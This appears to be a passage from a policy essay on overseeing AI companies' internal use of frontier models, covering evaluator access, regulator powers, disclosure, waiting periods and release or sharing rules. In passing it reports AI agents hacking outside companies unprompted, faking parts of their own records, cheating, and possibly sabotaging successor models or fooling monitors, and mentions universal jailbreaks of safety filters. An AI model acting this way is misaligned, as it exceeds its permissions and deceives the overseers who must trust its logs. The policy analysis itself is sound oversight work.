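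Money creates the same pressure. METR refuses payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it uses free access to the company's models for its analysis. Accenture's work depends on Anthropic's money. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund, which could pay for both as long as companies didn't cut their contributions when they disliked a finding.

Outside evaluators' right to publish has improved the most. In October, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review, but by November METR could publish its conclusions freely. Anthropic still decides which evidence readers see, and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a mistake. Someone trusted by both sides could settle disputed redactions, and a fixed publication date would stop a disagreement from delaying the report until the models in it were obsolete.

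The last condition is that the company can't withdraw when it expects bad news. An agreement could run for a fixed term, require the company to announce if it leaves, and let the evaluators disclose any request the company refused. Leaving would then at least be embarrassing. But a company that has only promised to let evaluators in can decline to renew the agreement when it expires.

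## Access and powers for regulators

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a regulator with a legal right of access doesn't need the company's invitation. But such access could range from reading a quarterly form to halting a training run.

| Power | What officials learn | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular disclosure | What the company knows and chooses to write down | Staff time, some risk of leaks | Officials can't check it |
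| Answers on demand | The documents, logs or data they ask for | Legal work and interruptions | They have to know what to ask |
| Testing of internal models | What a model can do, and something of how it behaves | Computing power, skilled testers, tight security | How staff use the model day to day |
| Inspectors on site | Daily practice, including things nobody thought to report | The most skilled people and the most exposure of secrets | Inspectors can watch but not intervene |
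| Orders to delay or stop | Nothing directly | Lost work, sometimes over a false alarm | Knowing when to give the order |

These powers work best together. An agency that could stop a training run but received no reports would have to rely on press coverage to learn when to intervene.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show what each kind of access or power might add. Quarterly reports would probably have left out the agents' message board, because the OpenAI staff who saw it did not think it was a reason to stop the test. Officials with the right to have their questions answered would have had no reason to ask about it. If they had tested the research model themselves, they would have found that it was capable and persistent at hacking, but testing one agent at a time would not have shown that 1,200 of them were sharing files. An inspector in the office might have seen the June 27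 alert and asked why the test was still running, or might have deferred to the on-call staff. Only an official with the power to stop work could have overruled OpenAI and prevented the restart on July 7. That would have required more caution than OpenAI showed, but not a better understanding of the agents, and an official can more easily be cautious because they are not trying to finish a model.

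### What companies could disclose

California and New York require summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither state specifies which facts about the models a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of these facts. The list covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the model too. This is deliberately broader than the usual definition of internal deployment, so that a company can't escape the reporting duty for its main research model by releasing it to customers.

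The questions fall into four categories, with examples such as these:

- Capabilities: how the internal models are related to the public ones, where their abilities differ, how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models internally they use.
- Usage: which tasks they do, whether they typically work for minutes or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the frontier training pipeline a human expert reviews.
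- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors them, whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors, and how they score on tests of misalignment.
- Governance: who can use them, which uses the company prohibits, and what staff will do if a model behaves in a concerning way.

If a developer discloses, for example, that its internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can guess what safety training it had and trace flaws from one generation to the next.

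The paper suggests a report every 90 days or whenever the company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever is sooner. Benchmark scores would be due on the same schedule or after a major internal update. A fixed date is easy to enforce, while a trigger catches changes earlier but relies on the company to notice them and admit that they matter. Charnock and colleagues relay a proposal to reduce the work by letting the length of each report depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one. They prefer a separate document to a section in a launch document, partly because it would not depend on the company continuing to launch models. Anthropic's pause has since made that a practical concern.

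Disclosing figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy or let rivals learn of a big training run long before launch. A rival that learns the company has moved more of its chips to internal research may feel it has to do the same, so transparency could speed up the race. A detailed description of the company's monitoring would help attackers and any misaligned model that read it. Companies might also examine themselves less closely to avoid finding something they would have to report.

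Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this by publishing only a general account, delaying some of it, and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They admit that confidentiality can't protect a company from a regulator that objects to what it reads, though for the public that is a reason to have the reports.

They also concede that outsiders cannot easily verify a report, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because their published safety frameworks leave a written record. This seems optimistic. Anthropic's August statement about its research speed was honest and on the record, but it gave readers the wrong impression until METR saw the private version. A regulator that could only read the reports could not have corrected that impression.

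For companies that won't answer every question, the paper prioritizes four: how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety mitigations apply to the internal models, which behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of the changes to the training pipeline humans review. The last is probably the most valuable for a closed loop.

### An example report

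Suppose an imaginary company called Larkfield sells one model and uses a better one internally. Its quarterly report might look like this.

| Category | What Larkfield publishes | What it tells only the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The internal model succeeds the public one and is much better at coding and hacking | Its benchmark scores; it uses 38% of the computing power for running models internally, up from 22% |
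| Usage | It writes training code and training data, often for several hours without steering | Experts reviewed 31% of changes to the training pipeline, down from 62% |
| Safety mitigations | Another model monitors its actions, and staff test the monitor | Staff fooled the monitor in 7 of 50 attempts |
| Governance | About 900 employees can use it; it may not alter its own weights | Staff broke the access rules twice, and how managers responded |

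The public learns that Larkfield has a development loop and that the model in it is much more capable than the company's product. The regulator also learns that human review of the pipeline has halved, and should ask how many changes there were to review.

Suppose there were 1,500 changes in the previous quarter and 4,000 in this one. Experts would then have reviewed 930 changes last quarter and 1,240 this quarter, so they would be doing more work. But the number of changes that no expert reviewed would have risen from 570 to 2,760, almost five times as many. The paper's question covers only the proportion reviewed, which would not show either increase.

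To find out what the unreviewed changes did, the regulator would need a right to have its questions answered. It could read a random sample of the changes rather than all of them. If 1% were harmful, a sample of 300 would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one harmful change. Somebody would still have to recognize it, and sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake would be hard to spot.

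Timing is also a weakness. If Larkfield began using the model on day 10 of the quarter and decided that this was not a significant change, the regulator would hear about it 80 days later. By then, a company that builds a new model every two months would already be using the next one.

### What access governments have now

| Institution | Legal basis | Unreleased models | Models never meant for release |
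|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements | Access before launch, if the company cooperates | No right of access |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary cooperation | Access before launch, if the company cooperates | No right of access |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Can demand information and access | Disputed |

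CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Voluntary access can still be useful. Charnock and colleagues note that the two companies gave CAISI and AISI nonpublic versions of their safety filters, and that government testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

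A June 2026 executive order, EO 14409, added a second American route, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). National security agencies set a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the government asks participating developers to hand over any model that meets the threshold for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. This is voluntary too. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. Because the 30-day period is tied to a release to partners, it does not apply to a model that is never released to them.

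*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a strong technical reputation but no legal power to make a company share a model. It depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in September, of the American government. That month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reason given was "because they're American companies". AISI's access was in doubt for 17 days, until Washington reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

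In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no statutory right of access to models, weak controls on internal deployment and training, and no power to halt deployment (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

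The same government had proposed new powers over AI companies in October, in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding AI security incidents and preventing repeats, with further legislation and consultation to follow. If the narrower reading is right, the amendment is compatible with Reynolds' position, because investigating an incident is different from testing every model in advance. On that reading, officials would also have to wait for an incident before using the powers.

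The EU has by far the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), demand corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, three weeks after these powers took effect, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

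On September 11, a reporter asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in Europe.

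Whether these powers apply to a model that never goes on sale depends on the unsettled reading of the Act described earlier. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the law. But even if the Act does cover such a model, the Commission can't recall it from a market it never entered. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require companies to reduce risks, and it is unclear whether that includes ordering a company to stop using a model in its own research.

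### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

American bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work inside the companies they oversee. Unlike METR, they have a legal right of entry, and the companies need a charter or license to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power plants to give its resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei proposes much the same access for embedded evaluators. The NRC also forbids plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, and no AI company has yet offered to adopt such a rule.

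Like other federal employees, bank examiners and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors can be prosecuted for leaking trade secrets. Most of what examiners find at a bank stays confidential, partly because bad news can start a run, but the NRC publishes its inspection reports, except for security details and proprietary information. The NRC's approach is a better model for AI, where the public's lack of knowledge is a large part of the problem.

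To limit regulatory capture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years and bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

These rules help, but they don't guarantee that an agency will act. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until February. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through its lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner money. Bank supervisors failed similarly at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

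Both agencies normally get a company to make changes by giving it a list of problems to fix. Companies usually comply because the agency can follow up with fines and binding orders, so an inspector who could only make recommendations would get less done.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, calls on Congress to require the kind of assessment that METR had to ask for, and cites nuclear power as a precedent. It claims that the United States created an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a meltdown, but one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC replaced it in 1975, nine years after fuel partly melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. The NRC put resident inspectors at every plant only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The precedent is a good argument for inspectors, but it also suggests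 that governments may not appoint them until after a serious accident.

Apollo Research draws lessons from other industries, particularly chemicals, where officials can hold a manufacturer to declared limits before general sale and treat small-scale research more leniently. Applied to AI, this would mean regulating an activity rather than a product. A company might declare that 500 copies of a model will write training code without access to customer data, and inspectors could check its logs against that declaration. Small experiments would be exempt. The weakness of this approach is that the number of copies may be a poor measure of danger, unlike the quantity of a chemical. A single AI agent with the wrong permissions could do more damage than 500 copies without them.

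The comparisons fail in other ways. AI has no approved design for an inspector to check against, and a model may be replaced within months of an inspector learning about it, whereas a nuclear plant's approved design may not change much in 40 years. Inspectors can walk around a reactor, but they can observe thousands of agents only through logs and other software, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own records. An inspector at an AI company may also need to see the training method that gives the company its lead, while a utility loses little if a rival learns how its cooling pumps work.

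### Objections to government access

Leaks are a serious risk. A US government employee, for example, exposed xAI's internal models. If many countries each demanded their own copy of a frontier model, foreign spies would have many more places to steal it from. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries with institutes similar to AISI.

Regulators can avoid the worst of this by never holding the weights. They can test a model on the company's own computers, with every query recorded, and share their conclusions with allies rather than their access. Telecompaper reports that the British bill would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Knowledge is harder to contain, because a useful training trick may fit in one sentence and an inspector who changes jobs will still remember it. This is a good reason to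 start with reports and tests, and to send inspectors only to the few companies whose models do much of their own development.

Skilled staff are in even shorter supply. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Sending six people to each of five companies, as METR has done at one, would use 30 of them. The shortage limits inspections much more than it limits reading reports. The Federation of American Scientists suggests borrowing experts from research centers that the US government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess, though the federation admits that this extra step would take time. AISI has recruited good people on government salaries, so the shortage is not hopeless.

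Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks pay will lead to Anthropic capturing the evaluators who work alongside its staff. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf expects that evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will come from people invested in the company. Karpf compares this to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and points out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

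Karpf objects more broadly to letting companies design their own supervision. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, including a mandate for the testing it already does. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

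Karpf is right to worry about who decides, because companies that choose which records count as evidence can build a supervisory system around the things they already do well. But a rule isn't bad just because it suits Anthropic, and Amodei does want governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Regulators also can't write sensible requirements for training logs without asking the people who keep them. Officials could take the companies' advice in public, set the requirements themselves, and fund inspectors through a compulsory levy on the companies, as American nuclear plants and national banks already pay for much of their own regulation. Legal independence is necessary but not enough, since the Fed and the NRC had most of these protections and still failed at times.

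Governments could also misuse their access. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic used to make. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and noted that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. A government with early access could favor friendly firms or punish unfriendly ones without anyone being able to prove it.

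The danger is real, but keeping regulators weak does not prevent it. The White House cut off British testers' access through a request that rested on no statute, so a court had nothing to review. A law could give one agency the right to inspect models and another any power over who gets to use them, and require written reasons that companies could challenge. It could also require reports to legislators from both parties. Without such limits, compulsory access would give officials more information that they could keep from the public.

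The remaining drawback is delay, because holding a strong model back for testing also holds back medical research and the discovery of software flaws that defenders need to fix. Reports and resident inspectors need not delay anything, because the company can keep working while officials read and watch. Stop orders do delay work, and an agency that doesn't fully understand the technology will sometimes issue one wrongly.

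The law could limit the harm from mistaken orders to stop a company by making each order expire within days unless the agency produces evidence for extending it. If an agency wrongly stopped a company five times a year for three days each, the company would lose 15 days, or about 4% of the year.

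## Waiting periods, mandatory release and shared access

Reports and inspections leave a development loop running until somebody finds a reason to interrupt it. Other proposals would change the loop itself by requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its research, release the model to the public first, or share it with competitors. These rules would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not officials had found a problem.

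### A speed limit on development

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. The first three, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, would let people see more of what a company is doing. The fourth would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun their safety and security. The fifth would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

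A waiting period would distinguish AI's routine help with research from a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. The law would not need to list acceptable tasks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

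Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended and cites investor pressure to keep pace with rivals. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. He calculates that if Anthropic were six generations away from losing control of its AI, waiting 14 days per generation would postpone the loss by 84 days.

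A waiting period gives people who already have access more time to use it, but it doesn't give anyone else access. An assessment like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Two weeks is probably enough to run a standard set of tests on one model and read some of its logs.

The timing formula shows how much a wait might help outsiders catch up. In the faster of the earlier examples, a company builds a new model every two months, and outsiders need ten months to see a model, assess it and act. With 30-day months, and with the wait added to each generation,

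further generations = 300 / (60 + wait in days).

| Wait | Length of a generation | Further generations in ten months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 5 |
| 14 days | 74 days | About 4 |
| 60 days | 120 days | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 150 days | 2 |

To bring the number down to one, the company would have to wait 240 days each time. A 14-day wait has less effect on a slower company. With four-month generations, it would reduce the number only from 2.5 to about 2.2.

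These figures overstate the effect because the formula assumes that research stops during each wait, when in practice it continues with the previous model. With a 60-day wait, that model would be about as far behind Anthropic's newest as the company's public models have been on average this year, and those were still useful for research.

Gould and Bostock tried to allow for this with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, who works there, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both analyses rely on the same group's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.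 Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous.

In September, Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast" under the slowdown then under discussion, but he also hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that the current proposal would gain far less time than that. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, which it may not, a full year's delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months.

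Anthropic's other delay looks even smaller by this measure. The company put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because research continues while the training run is on hold, so a delay can set a company back significantly against its rivals and barely slow the loop.

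### Public release before use

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposed on November 24 that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Brinton mainly objects to secrecy, arguing that if an intelligence explosion is coming, people should at least be able to watch it. Eight days later, Patel proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a model would have to be public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.

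Brinton's rule covers all internal AI research but has no waiting period, and Brinton concedes that it would not slow development enough by itself. Patel's rule applies to building successor models. Under either rule, a company could keep a model private forever as long as it didn't use the model for the restricted work. Patel wants companies to take the time to build filters and monitors before a release. Patel expects the rule to help developers correct their models' faults, alert the public and governments to what is coming, keep the leading company from amassing too much power, and ease the race between companies.

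In the timing example, three of the ten months are spent waiting for access. Brinton's rule would remove them, leaving 210 days, or 3.5 generations of 60 days each. Under Patel's rule, outsiders would already have had a model for 90 days when the company started using it in research, so only 120 of their 210 days would remain. Each generation would take 150 days, so the company would complete 0.8 of a generation before outside action took effect, compared with 2 under a 90-day wait in private. Outsiders could therefore act before the successor had started any research of its own.

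Like the earlier result, this one is optimistic because older models keep working. It also assumes that outsiders can learn what they need from the version they get.

### Is a model too dangerous to release also too dangerous to use?

One objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies, in a four-step argument, that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor.

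1. Building a more capable successor is the most dangerous thing a company can do with a model.
2. The problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before the model can safely build a successor.
3. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it has not solved all of those problems.
4. It should therefore not use the model to build a successor.

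Patel compares such a company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. AdamYedidia restates the argument as saying that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

Step 1 is plausible for a model that might deceive its developers. Such a model has limited permissions when a customer uses it, but in the training pipeline it could pass on its aims to more capable models. The risk also depends on how likely a disaster is, not only on how bad it would be. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though the company was using them in its research. Releasing a model that could walk a novice through making a pandemic virus might well be more dangerous than using it internally.

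Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Public risk comes largely from malicious users, while internal risk comes largely from the model's own conduct. A model that never deceives anyone and does exactly what its user wants would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor if a company released it without filters. The company's own engineers could use the same model to build a successor with little danger of that kind. If one person in a million would try to make a weapon, a product with 100 million users has about 100 such people, while a company of 5,000 most likely has none.

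The safeguards differ too. A filter that blocks questions about viruses won't stop an agent from altering training data. Safe behavior in a public product is also poor evidence that a model is safe to use internally. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the summer's break-ins, in which models attacked outside companies without being told to. The OpenAI models might still have seemed harmless in ChatGPT.

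Patel's argument is stronger on monitoring. Patel says that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a user build a weapon, they can't be trusted to notice a group of agents sabotaging the next model. Sabotage is probably harder to catch, because a user has to type a request, which gives the monitor something to look for, while an agent hiding from its developers may leave no obvious sign. Insiders also complicate the comparison with the public, because an executive who wanted to seize power would be a malicious user with unusually good access.

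So the argument works against a company that withholds a model because it can't trust or monitor it, but not against one that trusts the model and distrusts its customers. Anthropic's official reason for pausing releases is the risk of misuse by customers, and Parekh reports that the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. The employees who told Mills that some models had been hard to control described a problem with the models themselves.

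A law could use this difference by requiring a company to tell a regulator why it is withholding a model, and by barring the model's use in research if the reason is the model's own conduct. Companies would then have an incentive to cite their customers' conduct instead, so somebody would have to check the explanation.

Even if all four steps were sound, they would show only that a company should be *able* to release a model safely before using it to build another. An evaluator could in principle certify this without a release. Patel wants an actual release because it has other benefits and because a company judging whether its own model is ready has an obvious conflict of interest.

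### The case for keeping the strongest models inside

A company can withdraw a model from sale, but it can't take back weapon-making instructions that the model has already given someone. Filters reduce this danger without removing it, because determined users keep trying new approaches. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and 100 malicious users make 100 attempts each, about ten attempts will succeed. British and American government testers have found ways around both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters.

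When a model that is very good at hacking finds a flaw in widely used software, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit each flaw until that work is done. A company can give defenders a head start by releasing the model to a few security teams first. Under Patel's rule, this limited release would not count as public, so the company could not use the model for capability research for as long as the defenders needed, plus another 90 days.

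Releasing a model also makes it easier to steal. To serve millions of people, a company has to run copies in many data centers, some of which belong to its cloud partners. A thief who gets the weights has a model with no filters that nobody else can switch off. Parekh reports that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models in restricted computing clusters, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, using its own models to find many of them. The number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but a company with that much to fix had good reason to wait before copying a more valuable model to more data centers.

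Rivals can benefit from a model without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, compressed a year of unsettled policy debate into a single news cycle. Even if released models refused to do AI research, as Patel suggests, competitors could learn from their answers on programming or mathematics.

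The last reason is that a company can put staff to work on safety if they aren't preparing a launch. According to Parekh, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A withheld model can help with that work too. Mandatory release, unlike a plain waiting period, might also make launches less careful, because a company racing its rivals would lose research time for every day it spent improving its filters.

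Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, took the argument for staying private to its extreme. It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that product deadlines and commercial pressure would not rush its work. If such a company succeeded on its first attempt, the public would never be exposed to a series of flawed and increasingly dangerous models.

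But if developers withheld AI until it was superintelligent, the first public test would be the one with the highest stakes, and schools, courts, banks and armies would have to adapt with no practice. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules. With gradual releases, a bad one also exposes a particular weakness while the models are still manageable. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it so hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it.

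The dangers of weapons, theft and copying are good reasons not to release some models, but they don't justify using those models to build stronger ones. A company could leave a dangerous model switched off, or use it only for safety and security, as Anthropic has promised to do for 14 days at a time. To justify closed-loop development, a company also needs a reason to hurry, and the usual one is that somebody less careful might build stronger models first.

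### Sharing internal models with competitors

A rule on shared access is meant to weaken that reason. Once a company started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too.

Suppose one company has the best programming model and another has the best biology data. If the first company keeps its model to itself, it can speed up all its research and may eventually overtake the second in biology too. If the model is shared, the second company can combine it with its better data. The first company then gains much less from automating AI research and has less reason to race toward it. Companies already guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

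Shared access has some advantages over public release. It would keep the model from terrorists and ordinary criminals while giving it to competitors' safety teams, who have the skill, computing power and commercial motive to find its faults. If Anthropic or Google had been able to test OpenAI's research model before July, their staff might have noticed that it tended to look for ways to cheat. Officials would also have less to do under such a rule, since they would not have to decide whether any model was safe.

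Requiring companies to release or share their best models might speed up AI development at first. Companies that had fallen behind would gain the best research tool in the industry, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among six strong competitors than among two. A company could also comply in name only, by serving a weaker version or charging extremely high prices. And companies would still have a reason to build good programming models besides automating research, because customers pay a lot for them.

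The bigger drawback for oversight is that the sharing would still exclude the public. A handful of companies would know what each other's models could do, and they might prefer to settle problems quietly rather than invite new regulation. Letting independent evaluators use the shared models and publish their findings would fix part of this. Evaluators would then have access somewhat like METR's today, except that a company could not withdraw it.

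### Bans and caps

Some members of Congress want to prohibit this kind of development rather than slow it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In a November headline, Reason magazine said the ban would criminalize today's AI. The same month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Congress has not passed either ban.

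A ban on recursive self-improvement has to define it, and both easy definitions fail. If the law forbids AI systems to contribute to AI research, companies must give up the AI coding and data work they have relied on for years. If it forbids only research with no human involvement, a company can comply by having one engineer approve each training run with little scrutiny. A waiting period mostly avoids this problem because it regulates when a company can use a model more than what the model does.

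OpenAI has proposed limits on capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported in November that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a text has N pieces, and the model gave the piece that actually came i-th a probability of p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

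OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed capping AI capability by setting a minimum perplexity, a score that is lower for better models. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight, for example, has a perplexity of 8. Companies would agree not to go below the minimum until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. He warned that AI might begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. Going by METR's findings at Anthropic, it already has. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

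On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is hard to dispute because the proposal gives no number or date.

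The idea is still useful because a company can measure perplexity during training, long before anyone decides whether to release the model. An evaluator with a secret test text could check the result. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and much of a model's research ability comes from later training by trial and error. A company could make its agents far more capable while their perplexity hardly changed, or even got worse. This is presumably why Pachocki wants to use other measures as well.

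### Ways around the rules

Under a release rule, a company could release a much weaker version of its model under the same name and use the full version in its research. Patel accepts some difference between the two versions, as the example of Mythos and Fable shows. An evaluator could confirm that both use the same weights, then run the same tests on each to see how much the filters and other restrictions change the results.

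"Public" also needs a definition. A company that charged $10,000 a question, or accepted only 50 customers, could claim to have released a model that almost nobody had used. The law might cap the price in proportion to the cost of running the model, and start the 90 days only once the model had reached a minimum amount of use.

Defining what counts as a new model is harder, since companies retrain theirs constantly. If a waiting period applied only when a model was at least five AECI points better than the one before, a company could deploy a series of models that were each four points better and never wait. A company improving at Anthropic's recent pace would have a new model in such a series about every 50 days. Comparing each version with the last model that had completed its wait would close this loophole, since the small improvements would add up.

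A company could also keep using a model while claiming that its training wasn't finished. Amodei's 14-day period begins "after training", but a half-trained model may already be good enough to write code or grade answers. The period, or the ban, would have to begin with the first useful version. Better software around a model, or more computing power for each answer, can also improve its research without changing the model.

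The exemption for safety work is sensible but easy to abuse. Teaching a model to follow complicated instructions, or finding out why it cheats on tests, makes it both safer and more useful. A company could honestly describe a lot of its research as either safety or capabilities work, and during a waiting period it would have a strong incentive to call it safety work. Someone independent would need to read the logs to see what the model had been working on, so even a simple waiting period depends on the kind of access that embedded evaluators have.

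### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the American lead shrinks. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait sets American companies back 126 days, and Chinese companies lose no time, the wait would use up about 70% of a six-month lead or 35% of a twelve-month one.

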